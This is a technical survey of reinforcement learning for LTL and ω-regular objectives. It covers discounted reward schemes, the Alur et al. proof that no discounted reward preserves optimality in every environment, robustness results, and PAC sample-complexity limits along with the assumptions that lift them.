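With ζ = 0.99 and a leak of ℓ = 0.001, the loop that is certain to fail has a value of about 0.91. The other option has value 0.5 for every ζ, so the agent chooses the loop. It chooses correctly only if ζ > 1/(1 + ℓ), which is about 0.999 here. A smaller leak requires a ζ even closer to 1.

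| ζ | Value of the loop with leak 0.001 | Value of the loop with leak 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.999 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.9999 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.99999 | 0.010 | 0.500 |

The two-factor scheme gives the same values with γ_B in place of ζ, because every state in the loop is accepting and γ never applies. The denser schemes of Hahn and colleagues multiply the values of both options by 1/(1 − ζ), which leaves their order unchanged.

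Knowing which transitions are possible would not help, because they are the same for both leaks. For any ζ chosen in advance, a leak smaller than (1 − ζ)/ζ makes the agent choose the wrong action. So none of these schemes is an optimality-preserving translation, and a 2021 proof shows that no scheme with discounted rewards can be one.

This is consistent with the theorems behind the schemes, which prove only that a safe parameter exists for each MDP. With a leak of 0.001, the losing loop has f = 1000 accepting transitions on average before the run dies, and the gap δ is 0.5, so the condition (1 − ζ) · f_max < δ requires ζ > 0.9995, somewhat more than the example needs. The threshold of Bozkurt and colleagues depends on the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies. A learner cannot calculate f_max, δ or this difference without the transition probabilities.

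### Choosing the parameters from partial knowledge

Earlier work had proved that suitable parameters exist. In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) tried to show how to choose them. They also generalised the two-factor scheme by adding a counter to the product MDP that records the number n of accepting states visited so far, up to a maximum K. The next accepting visit earns a reward Rₙ of at most U, followed by a discount of 1 − Rₙ, and γ applies everywhere else. With K = 0 and R₀ = U, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

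The counter lets the designer give smaller rewards for early accepting visits, which may be followed by a dead end. Suppose a corridor contains ten accepting states and then a dead end, and U = 0.1. With a constant reward, the corridor returns 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If the reward rises in equal steps from 0 towards 0.1 over the ten visits, the corridor returns only about 0.37. The counter makes little difference against the leaking loop, because nearly all of the loop's thousand or so visits come after the counter has reached its maximum.

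For the parameters, Shao and Kwiatkowska use three quantities. C is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run enters a rejecting component, D is the expected number of non-accepting states before a successful run enters an accepting one, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. Their recipe is

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D)

They derive the recipe for a gap of about 0.5 between the best policy and the next best. The leaking loop has a gap of exactly 0.5 and C = 1000, so the recipe gives U = 0.001. The loop's return is then 0.5002, slightly above the 0.5 of the right choice. The general bound in their proof allows failing runs a return of up to 1 − (1 − U)ᶜ, which is about 0.63 for this U. The recipe is therefore a rule of thumb that does not guarantee the right policy, even when C is exact.

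When C, D and N are unknown, Shao and Kwiatkowska assume the learner knows the number of states |S| and the smallest positive transition probability p_min, and they bound C and D by |S|/p_min and N by |S|. These bounds do not hold in general. For example, the bound on N fails if an accepting state always moves to a second state, which returns with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays put. The average time between accepting visits is then 101 steps, but |S| is 2.

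The bound on C can be wrong by enough to produce the wrong policy. Suppose three accepting states form a chain. At each step the run moves forward with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the first state of the chain. Moving forward from the third state leads to a dead state, so the run fails once it makes three forward moves in a row, which takes 1,110 steps on average. With a starting state and an alternative that succeeds with probability 0.9, the MDP has six states and p_min = 0.1, so the supposed bound on C is 60. With U = 1/60 and a constant reward, the chain's return is about 0.95. The agent therefore prefers the chain, which is certain to fail, to the alternative, whose return is 0.9.

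In Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments, the method learned quickly. One environment has a row of accepting states that is easy to reach but leads to a dead end, while the right route passes through a gate that opens only some of the time. The agent learned the right route with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. It failed when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9, but stricter values (U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995) did not hurt performance. The single-factor method of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge on this task.

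On a slippery frozen lake, their agent reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Much of this gain came from another technique, which they call counterfactual imagining. After each real step, the learner works out what would have happened if the automaton had been in each of its other states, and updates those values too.

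Shao's later thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), presents the same method and makes explicit its assumption of finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many states, a run may never enter a closed component, so the argument about its long-run behaviour no longer applies. Shao repeats the recipe based on |S| and p_min, and leaves open the problem of giving a guarantee without any assumptions about the environment.

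## The 2021 proof that no discounted reward works for every environment

Every scheme in the previous section has a parameter whose safe value depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that no scheme can avoid this dependence if the rewards are discounted and the environment is not modified. Their proof uses only the goal of reaching a target once, and it covers rewards that depend on the entire history of a run.

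### The order of the choices

An optimality-preserving translation is a computable function. Its input consists of the states S, the actions A, the initial state s₀, the labels and the goal φ. Its output is a reward specification φ′, which for discounted rewards means a reward machine R together with a discount factor γ. As stated earlier, the translation must have this property:

for every P, every policy that is optimal for φ′ is also optimal for φ

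The designer can tailor the reward R and discount factor γ to the goal, the states and the actions, but must choose them without knowing the transition probabilities P, which may be anything.

If the designer knew P before writing the reward, they could compute a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability, then write a reward machine that tracks the automaton's state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action this policy prescribes. This would work for any γ, but the designer would already have the best policy and wouldn't need a learner to find it.

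The property requires every policy that earns the maximum reward to be optimal for the goal. A policy can still be optimal for the goal without earning the maximum reward, for instance because it takes longer than necessary to reach the target. A reward of 0 everywhere doesn't count as a translation, because it makes every policy reward-optimal, including those that fail.

### A fast option and a slow one

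Suppose the agent has to reach a goal state and can choose between two actions in the starting state. The action *fast* reaches the goal at once with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead state that the agent can never leave. The action *slow* reaches the goal with probability q = 0.001 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always chooses *slow* reaches the goal with probability 1, after 1,000 steps on average, so *slow* is the right choice.

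Now give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The value of *fast* is p. The value v of always choosing *slow* satisfies v = q + (1 − q)γv, so

v = q / (1 − γ(1 − q))

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.001/0.01099, or about 0.091, compared with 0.5 for *fast*. The agent therefore gives up certain success for a 50% chance of success. Trying *slow* a few times before switching to *fast* is also worse than choosing *fast* immediately, because each failed try reduces the value of later rewards by 1%.

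The agent chooses correctly if v > p. Multiplying out gives q > p − pγ(1 − q), and therefore

γ > (p − q) / (p(1 − q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the threshold is 0.499/0.4995, or about 0.999. Its distance from 1 is q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)), so it tends to 1 as q tends to 0, that is, as the slow option gets slower.

| Success probability q per step | Smallest safe γ | Value of *slow* at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
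| 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 0.9899 | 0.503 |
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.010 |

*Slow* has satisfaction probability 1 in every row. A better *fast* option also raises the threshold on γ. With q = 0.001 and p = 0.9, γ has to exceed 0.99989.

Changing the reward doesn't remove the problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues use almost the same example, but they give a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the goal state, and their slow route begins with one extra step. With the numbers above and γ = 0.99, *fast* then earns 49.5 and *slow* about 8.9.

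A fixed penalty for failure can be too large for one environment and too small for another. Suppose entering the dead state gives a reward of −2. At p = 0.5, *fast* has value 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent correctly prefers *slow* if *slow* can succeed. But if q = 0, *fast* is the only way to reach the goal, and the agent still avoids it because waiting forever has value 0. If instead p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, *fast* has value 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the agent takes it, although *slow* would have succeeded for certain.

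### The proof

Alur and colleagues use this pattern in Theorem 1 to prove that no discounted reward works for every environment. Their MDP has four states and three adjustable probabilities.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | a₁ | to s₁ with probability p₁, otherwise to s₃ |
| s₀ (start) | a₂ | to s₂ with probability p₂, otherwise to s₃ |
| s₂ (waiting) | a₁ | stays with probability p₃, otherwise to s₁ |
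| s₁ (goal) and s₃ (dead) | a₁ | stays forever |

The agent chooses only once, at s₀. Action a₁ corresponds to *fast* and a₂ to *slow*. Suppose a single reward machine and discount factor γ preserve optimality for all values of p₁, p₂ and p₃. Rescaling the rewards and adding a constant to all of them leaves the order of the policies unchanged, so the proof can assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

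1. Set all three probabilities to 1. Action a₁ now leads straight to the goal, and a₂ leads to an endless wait in s₂. Each produces a single run; call their discounted sums G (goal) and W (waiting). Since a₂ never reaches the goal, it must not be reward-optimal, so G = W + ε for some ε > 0.
2. Choose a number of steps t large enough that γᵗ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε/2. The rewards from step t onwards can then add at most ε/2 to any run's discounted sum.
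3. Lower p₃ to slightly below 1, so close that 1 − p₃ᵗ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/8. The agent will now leave s₂ and reach the goal with probability 1, but it almost certainly spends the first t steps waiting, just as in step 1. Write Wₜ for the rewards of those steps, which are at most W. The expected reward of a₂ is at most Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/8. The first two terms cover the runs that wait at least t steps, and the last covers the rare runs that leave earlier, since no run can earn more than 1/(1 − γ).
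4. Steps 1 and 2 give G ≥ Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/2. So p₁ can also fall slightly below 1 while p₁G stays at or above Wₜ + γᵗ/(1 − γ) + ε/4. The expected reward of a₁ is at least p₁G, which exceeds that of a₂ by at least ε/8.

When p₂ = 1, action a₂ reaches the goal with probability 1 and a₁ reaches it only with probability p₁ < 1, yet a₁ yields more discounted reward. This contradicts the assumption that the rewards preserve optimality.

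For a reward of 1 on entering the goal and γ = 0.99, the first step gives G = 1, W = 0 and ε = 1. The recipe then gives t = 528, p₁ = 0.75 and a probability of leaving s₂ of about 1 in 420,000 per step. These constants are much stricter than this reward requires, since with p₁ = 0.75 the agent already chooses wrongly when the probability of leaving s₂ is 0.03. The proof uses cautious constants because it has to work for every reward.

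In the proof, p₁ may have to be very close to 1, so the loss in satisfaction probability, 1 − p₁, could be tiny. But the same four states also produce large losses. Let D be the discounted sum of the run that goes straight to the dead state, and suppose that D < W < G. Define

w = (W − D) / (G − D)

When p₂ = 1 and p₃ is 1 or extremely close to it, a₂ earns about W and a₁ earns p₁G + (1 − p₁)D, so the agent chooses a₁ roughly when p₁ is above w. If p₃ = 1 and p₁ is just below w, the agent waits forever and gives up a success probability of about w. If p₃ is slightly below 1 and p₁ is just above w, the agent takes a₁ and gives up about 1 − w. At least one of these losses is about a half or more. If W doesn't lie between D and G, the loss can come close to 1. In the penalty example, w is 2/3, so the agent can lose nearly 2/3 by waiting and nearly 1/3 by taking a₁. Palasamudram and colleagues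 accordingly state the stronger result that no translation from reachability to discounted sums preserves even near-optimality.

### What memory can and cannot repair

Some failures of discounted rewards come from a lack of memory. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, where GLTL is their variant of LTL in which operators expire at random. An agent should reach a goal without passing through a bad state. Action a₁ takes the agent through a bad state and then to the goal, so it always fails the task. Action a₂ reaches the goal without passing through a bad state, except that with probability p the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. So a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

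The designer gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts r for every step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Being stuck costs 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 4r, so the two actions earn

a₁: 0.64 − 0.8r

a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

At p = 0.1, a₂ earns more when r is above 0.16. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty for getting stuck is 1.2r, which is more than the certain penalty of 0.8r for a₁. Raising r then makes a₂ look worse, so no positive r gives the right choice. This happens because the reward counts visits to bad states, while the task depends only on whether there are any.

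A reward machine solves this. If it gives 1 for reaching the goal only when no bad state has come before, a₁ earns 0 and a₂ earns 0.64(1 − p), so a₂ correctly ranks above a₁ for every p below 1.

Letting the reward depend on history does not help in the four-state MDP. Alur and colleagues point out that their proof never relies on a reward machine having finitely many states, so it works for any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole run so far. During the first t steps in s₂, the history is the same whether the wait will eventually end or go on forever. If it goes on forever, a₁ was the better choice, so the rewards for waiting have to add up to less than the rewards for reaching the goal. The same rewards apply during the wait in an environment where it will end. A reward with memory can give a special reward on arrival, but by then discounting has shrunk the total of all later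 rewards to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ).

The argument requires an upper limit on rewards. Without one, a reward of γ⁻ᵏ for first reaching the goal at step k would cancel the discount, so the expected discounted sum would equal the probability of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the reward for arriving at step 1,000 would be about 23,000, and later arrivals would need even larger rewards. A reward machine for a finite MDP cannot produce these rewards because it has only finitely many different ones. Such a reward would also cancel the discounting that makes these sums convenient for learning algorithms.

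Adding a deadline is a less drastic way to remove the difficulty. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that if a goal depends only on the first H steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 after H steps to the runs that satisfy it. Discounting then reduces the reward of every successful run by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But a deadline changes the goal. With H = 1,000 and q = 0.0001, *slow* has only about a 0.095 probability of succeeding in time, so *fast* becomes the right choice.

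### Safety goals

Alur and colleagues note that the proof adapts easily to safety. One way is to keep the four-state MDP and require the agent never to enter s₁. When all three probabilities equal 1, a₁ fails immediately and a₂ is safe forever, so this time the rewards must favour a₂ by some margin ε.

If p₃ is lowered slightly, waiting leads to s₁ with probability 1, but so late that its discounted reward hardly changes. Lowering p₁ slightly as well gives a₁ a small chance of ending in s₃, where the agent is safe forever. Action a₁ is then the only one with any chance of success, but a₂ still earns more discounted reward.

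The leaking loop from the previous section shows the same effect if the goal is to see b at every step. With a reward of 1 for each b and γ = 0.99, the agent chooses the loop, which is certain to fail eventually, over an option that has a 0.5 probability of staying safe forever.

### What Theorem 1 excludes

Theorem 1 is stronger than other claims about discounting that are easily confused with it. For instance, the *steady* and *gamble* example refutes only the scheme with a constant reward for accepting moves and a single γ close to 1. Other schemes, including the one that ends runs at random, get that example right, so it does not establish a general result about discounted rewards.

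Nor does Theorem 1 imply that discounting must fail in a particular environment. For *fast* and *slow* with q = 0.001, every γ above 0.999 works. The results of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues go further and guarantee a suitable parameter for every finite MDP. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

for every P, some choice of rewards and γ works (true)

some choice of rewards and γ works for every P (false)

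Theorem 1 is the negation of the second line, and it holds even for a single set of four states. In their tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues state the theorem under the assumption that the MDP is unknown, without which it would be false.

A robot designer who is confident that no useful wait lasts more than a few hundred steps can still pick γ = 0.99999, and it will probably work. Without such knowledge, no choice of γ is guaranteed to work. The theorem also assumes a fixed γ, so it doesn't apply to a learner that keeps raising γ as it learns.

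### Changing the environment as well as the reward

Theorem 1 keeps the MDP fixed and varies only the rewards. Some schemes from 2018 onwards also changed the MDP, for example by adding a sink state. Alur and colleagues therefore define a broader conversion, the sampling-based reduction, which may replace the MDP with a new one as long as a program can simulate the new MDP without knowing P.

A step-wise sampling-based reduction works as follows. Every state x of the new MDP contains a state β(x) of the original. When the agent takes an action ā in x, the simulator first draws a random number. With a probability that the designer has fixed in advance, the new MDP changes state without any step in the original. Otherwise the simulator picks an original action a at random from a fixed distribution α, calls step(a), and chooses a new state y that contains the original state it gets back. The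 new transition probabilities are

P̄(x, ā, y) = q₁(x, ā, y) + Σₐ α(a) · q₂(x, ā, a, y) · P(β(x), a, β(y))

Here q₁ describes the moves that bypass the original MDP, and q₂ describes how the simulator chooses y after a real step. The designer picks α, q₁ and q₂ without knowing P. The reduction also includes a function f that turns each policy for the new MDP into a policy for the original. The reduction preserves optimality if f turns every reward-optimal policy into one that maximises the satisfaction probability.

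The simplest example is the product of an MDP and a reward machine, whose states are pairs (s, u). Every step is a real step, so q₁ is 0 everywhere, and q₂ is 1 if the machine's state changes as its update function requires and 0 otherwise. The function f yields a policy that tracks u while acting in the original MDP.

Their Theorem 4 is another example. It converts rewards with a different discount factor in each state into rewards with a single factor, γ_max, the largest of the originals. In each state s, the run ends with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max, and if it continues, the reward is γ_max/γ(s) times the original. The expected reward of the step is unchanged, and future rewards are still discounted by γ_max · γ(s)/γ_max = γ(s) in expectation. When the theorem is applied to the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with factors 0.99 and 0.99999, runs end with a probability of about 0.01 at each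 accepting state, and the single discount factor is 0.99999. The two-factor scheme is thus a version of the sink scheme with slight discounting at every step.

Neither scheme preserves optimality in the full sense, because each is a family of reductions, and which of them are safe depends on P. In 2021 nobody knew whether a single reduction could work for every P.

### Small errors in the probabilities

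A learner that estimates the transition probabilities always gets them slightly wrong, so a policy that is optimal for its estimates needs to do well in the real environment too. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if, for every MDP M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every policy that is optimal in an MDP δ-close to M comes within ε of the optimum in M. Two MDPs are δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and no transition probability differs by more than δ.

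Discounted rewards are robust to small changes in transition probabilities. Littman and colleagues trace this to the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 1998. As in Theorem 1, only a limited number of early steps matter much, and a tiny change in the probabilities hardly alters what happens over those steps.

A small change in a transition probability can change a satisfaction probability much more than it changes a discounted sum. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per safe step, with γ = 0.99. If it stays safe forever, the discounted sum is 100. If it has a 0.0001 probability per step of falling into an unsafe state, the expected sum drops only to about 99, but the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0.

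Theorem 7, which Alur and colleagues credit to Littman and colleagues, uses such a jump to reverse the optimal policy. An agent that must stay safe has two actions. Action a₁ keeps it in its safe starting state with probability p₁ and otherwise leads to failure. Action a₂ leads to failure with probability p₂ and otherwise to a state that is safe forever.

| | p₁ = p₂ = 1 | p₁ = p₂ = 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
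| Always choose a₁ | safe with probability 1 | safe with probability 0 |
| Choose a₂ at once | safe with probability 0 | safe with probability δ |

The two MDPs are δ-close, however small δ is. In the second MDP, every attempt at a₁ risks failure and gains nothing, so the best policy is to choose a₂ immediately. In the first MDP, that policy is certain to fail. A learner that estimates both p₁ and p₂ at 0.999999 instead of 1 therefore chooses the worst possible policy instead of the best.

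In the second MDP of this example, even the optimal policy succeeds only with probability δ. The original version from Littman and colleagues avoids this. Its two actions lead to separate safe loops, in which the agent remains at each step with probability p₁ and p₂ respectively. If p₁ = 1 and p₂ is slightly below 1, the agent stays in the first loop forever but almost surely leaves the second and fails. Swapping the two values changes each by a tiny amount, but it reverses which action succeeds with probability 1 and which with probability 0.

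Jothimurugan and colleagues give a matching example for reachability. The agent can wait in either of two places. One has a tiny chance of leading to the goal at each step, and the other has none. A small error about which place can lead to the goal makes the agent wait forever in the other one. Limit-average rewards, which can express reachability and safety, are not robust either.

### Why near-optimal policies do not carry over

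Learning algorithms usually produce near-optimal policies, so a useful reduction should turn policies that nearly maximise reward into policies that nearly maximise the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if, for every MDP and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0, which may depend on P, such that f turns each policy within ε′ of the optimal reward into one within ε of the optimal satisfaction probability. A robust reduction also preserves exact optimality, because f turns a reward-optimal policy into one that is within every ε > 0 of the optimal satisfaction probability.

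Theorem 8 shows that no robust step-wise reduction can convert safety goals into discounted rewards, or into any other robust specification that always has an optimal policy. The proof combines the two MDPs from Theorem 7, M and M_δ, which differ only in P.

1. Suppose a robust reduction exists. It doesn't use P, so it produces the same new states, actions, rewards and f for both MDPs. Only the new transition probabilities differ. By the formula for P̄, they differ by at most δ, since each new step contains at most one real step.
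2. Fix some ε < 1, and take the ε′ that the reduction provides for M. Discounted rewards are robust, so for a small enough δ, a policy that is reward-optimal in the new version of M_δ is within ε′ of the optimal reward in the new version of M.
3. Take such a policy and apply f. The result must be within ε of the best satisfaction probability in M, because the reduction is robust. It must also be exactly optimal in M_δ, because robust reductions preserve optimality.
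4. By Theorem 7, no policy is both. Every optimal policy in M_δ fails with certainty in M.

Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 8 covers changes to the MDP, but it assumes more about the reduction. Neither theorem rules out a step-wise reduction to discounted rewards that changes the MDP and preserves exact optimality but gives no guarantee for near-optimal policies. Such a reduction would be hard to use with algorithms that never reach the optimum.

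The proof extends to reductions in which each new step contains several real steps, as long as there is a fixed limit on how many. Without that limit, the whole wait of the *slow* option could fit into a single new step, and discounting would no longer penalise the delay. Alur and colleagues warn that an MDP without this limit would be hard to simulate, because one of its steps could take arbitrarily long.

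### Four open problems

Alur and colleagues left four questions open:

1. Does an optimality-preserving translation exist from LTL to reward machines with limit-average rewards?
2. Does any step-wise sampling-based reduction from LTL to rewards, discounted or limit-average, preserve optimality for every P?
3. Does a robust reduction from LTL to discounted rewards exist if one new step may contain unboundedly many real steps?
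4. Does any learning algorithm converge in the limit to optimal performance for every LTL goal?

Le and colleagues answered yes to the first and fourth questions in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. Their translation also settles the second question, because a translation is a reduction that leaves the MDP unchanged.

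## Limits on learning from finitely many samples, and assumptions that lift them

In 2021 two groups proved that, for most LTL goals, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of samples fixed in advance, unless it is given more information about the environment than its states and actions. This limit also applies to algorithms that don't use rewards, such as one that estimates the transition probabilities by counting, builds the product MDP from its estimates and computes a policy as if the estimates were exact.

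### What a PAC guarantee promises

The usual standard for such promises is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Call a policy ε-optimal if its satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. Alur and colleagues call a learning algorithm PAC-MDP for a class of goals if there is a function h such that the following holds for every MDP, every goal φ in the class, every ε > 0 and every failure probability η > 0:

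with probability at least 1 − η, at most h(|S|, |A|, |φ|, 1/η, 1/ε) of the policies that the algorithm outputs are not ε-optimal

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and |φ| is the size of the goal. The algorithm is efficient if h is a polynomial. The algorithm outputs a policy after every step, so h limits the total number of bad outputs, although some may come late. Since h does not depend on the transition probabilities P, a designer can calculate the limit before taking the first sample.

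Efficient PAC-MDP algorithms exist for discounted rewards, since only a limited number of early steps matter much. Satisfaction probabilities have no such cut-off.

### Two environments that produce the same samples

Theorem 9 of Alur and colleagues shows that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety goals. The proof uses the two safe loops from the previous section, but the agent starts in one of them. Action a₁ keeps it there with probability p₁. Action a₂ moves it to the other loop, where it stays at each step with probability p₂. Dropping out of either loop means failure. The proof compares two versions of this example.

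| Version | p₁ | p₂ | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1 | 1 − δ | always a₁ |
| M₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | a₂ at once |

In each of M₁ and M₂, the right choice keeps the agent safe with probability 1, but no policy is ε-optimal in both if ε is below 1/2. A policy that is ε-optimal in M₁ must choose a₁ forever with probability at least 1 − ε, because choosing a₂ there even once almost surely leads to failure. In M₂, choosing a₁ forever almost surely leads to the unsafe state, so the same policy satisfies the objective there with probability at most ε, while the optimum is 1.

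The rest of the proof shows that an algorithm cannot tell the two versions apart in time.

1. Suppose a PAC-MDP algorithm exists. Set η = 0.1, fix some ε below 1/2 and let N be the resulting limit on bad policies. Since h does not depend on P, this N applies to both versions and to every δ.
2. Consider the first K = 2N + 1 outputs, and choose δ so small that (1 − δ)ᴷ ≥ 0.9. In either version, the first K samples then contain no rare transition with probability at least 0.9. They look exactly like samples from a third MDP, M, in which p₁ = p₂ = 1.
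3. The guarantee says that, with probability at least 0.9, at most N of these K policies are bad, so a majority are ε-optimal. In each version, this happens together with the absence of rare transitions with probability at least 0.8.
4. Now run the algorithm on M. Any history without rare transitions is at least as likely in M as in M₁ or M₂. So a majority of the outputs are ε-optimal for M₁ with probability at least 0.8, and a majority are ε-optimal for M₂ with probability at least 0.8. Two majorities would share a policy, which would be ε-optimal for both versions, so the two events exclude each other. Their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

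If N is a million, a δ of about 1 in 19 million is small enough, and a larger N only requires a smaller δ. Alur and colleagues add that the proof can be adapted to reachability. The proof also rules out PAC-MDP algorithms for limit-average rewards, because such rewards can express safety.

### Goals that a fixed number of steps can settle

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H labels of any sequence settle whether it satisfies the formula. The formula p ∧ X p, which requires p at the first two steps, is finitary with H = 2. The formula F p, which requires p at some step, is not finitary, because p may still occur however long it has been absent.

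This is stronger than Theorem 9 because it classifies each formula separately, while Theorem 9 needs only one bad safety goal. The setting is also easier for the learner, since the algorithm may sample any action in any state without travelling there and has to output only one policy, after N samples. For efficiency, N must be polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/η.

The proof starts with the goal F h ("reach h"). In the first MDP, one action in the starting state g leads to h with probability p, the other leads to a dead state q with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent in g. A second MDP swaps the two actions.

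1. Under any policy, the agent almost surely leaves g in the end, and an exit that succeeds in one MDP fails in the other. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1, so for ε < 1/2 it can be ε-optimal in at most one of them.
2. If the N samples contain no exit from g, they carry no information about which MDP produced them. In at least one of the two, the algorithm then outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at most 1/2.
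3. The samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the MDPs the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and keeping this below η requires

N ≥ log(2η) / log(1 − p)

For η = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small in an MDP with three states and two actions, no function of |S|, |A|, ε and η can cap the number of samples needed.

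To extend this to every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues look for a finite sequence of labels that can repeat forever and a fixed continuation. Switching to the continuation after any finite number of repetitions must give the formula the opposite truth value from repeating forever. For F p, the repeated labels omit p and the continuation contains it. For G p, the repeated labels all contain p and the continuation includes a step without it.

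The formula's Rabin automaton shows that such a stretch always exists. If a run can get from some accepting cycle to a rejecting one, the labels along the accepting cycle form such a stretch. If no run can, every run that enters an accepting cycle succeeds, so a finite prefix confirms every success. Likewise, if no run can get from a rejecting cycle to an accepting one, a finite prefix reveals every failure. A formula with both properties is finitary, so every non-finitary formula has a suitable stretch. Yang and colleagues label the waiting states with this stretch, one exit with more of it, and the other exit with the continuation. Satisfying the formula then amounts to taking the right exit, as with F h.

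Conversely, finitary goals are PAC-learnable, because each can be expressed as a reward of 1 for success within H steps, and PAC algorithms for such finite-horizon rewards already existed. The number of samples depends on H and on the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends this result beyond LTL to objectives whose value can be computed to any desired accuracy from a long enough prefix of the run, such as discounted sums.

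Yang and colleagues also measured how much existing algorithms depend on p. They combined five reward schemes, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, with three learning rules. They ran the resulting 15 algorithms on the two-action MDP with goal F h and on a gridworld with sticky cells. In the first environment, p took five values from 0.1 down to 0.001 and N took 21 values from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated the run until they had a good estimate of the probability of ending within 0.1 of the optimum.

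With the two-factor scheme and Q-learning, this probability rose from 0 to 1 as N grew, but the rise occurred at larger N when p was smaller. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed to reach a probability of 0.9 as growing exponentially. This is compatible with their lower bound, because they lowered p by a constant factor at each step, and growth in proportion to 1/p would then also multiply the number of samples by a constant factor. The other algorithms gave similar results. Yang and colleagues chose both environments to make a rare or slow transition decisive, so the experiment doesn't indicate how common such transitions are in practice.

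### Knowing how soon success arrives

Both impossibility proofs rely on a transition so rare that it does not appear in the samples. A guarantee may therefore be possible again if we assume a limit on how rare transitions can be, or on how long they can delay the outcome.

The first such result, in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014), predates the impossibility proofs. Kearns and Singh had measured the difficulty of average-reward problems by the return mixing time, the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward is close to its long-run value. Fu and Topcu adapted this measure to LTL. Their mixing time T is the number of steps after which, from every state, the optimal policy's probability of having reached an accepting end component is within ε of its probability of ever reaching one.

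Their algorithm counts transitions and treats a state as known once its estimates are accurate enough. It merges all unknown states into one imaginary state that counts as a success, then follows the best T-step policy for this optimistic model. Either that policy is nearly optimal in the real environment, or it has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps and collecting new data there. With probability at least 1 − η, the final policy is within 3ε of the optimum after a number of steps polynomial in T and the other parameters. The size of the automaton affects the computing time but not the number of samples.

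On an example with eight states and T = 15, Fu and Topcu needed 274,968 steps for a permitted error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, although the policy was already optimal at step 204,468. For a permitted error of 0.05, they needed 55,321 steps, and the actual error was 0.00445.

A bound on this mixing time is not enough by itself. In the MDP M₁ the agent starts inside an accepting end component, and in M₂ it can reach one in a single step. T is therefore at most 1 however small δ is, yet no algorithm can learn which action is right within a fixed number of samples. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that the learner also has to know which transitions are possible. Fu and Topcu discuss an action that has so far always returned the agent to the same state. The true probability of staying may be 1 or slightly less,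 and their algorithm sometimes restarts from a random state to deal with this.

The mixing time T is also hard to obtain. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, object that computing a mixing time is at least as hard as the original problem, and that the mixing time can be exponential in the size of the MDP. Fu and Topcu suggest starting with T = 1 and gradually raising it, but the learner then cannot tell when T is large enough.

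### Knowing the smallest transition probability

Ashok and colleagues instead assume a known number p_min such that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. This removes the MDPs M₁ and M₂ with δ below p_min from consideration. It also gives a simple test for end components. Suppose the agent seems to be trapped in a set of states. If some action could lead out, it would do so with probability at least p_min, so n samples of that action would miss the exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this below η, the learner needs

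n ≥ log(η) / log(1 − p_min)

With η = 0.001, this is 688 samples per action for p_min = 0.01 and 6.9 million for p_min = 10⁻⁶.

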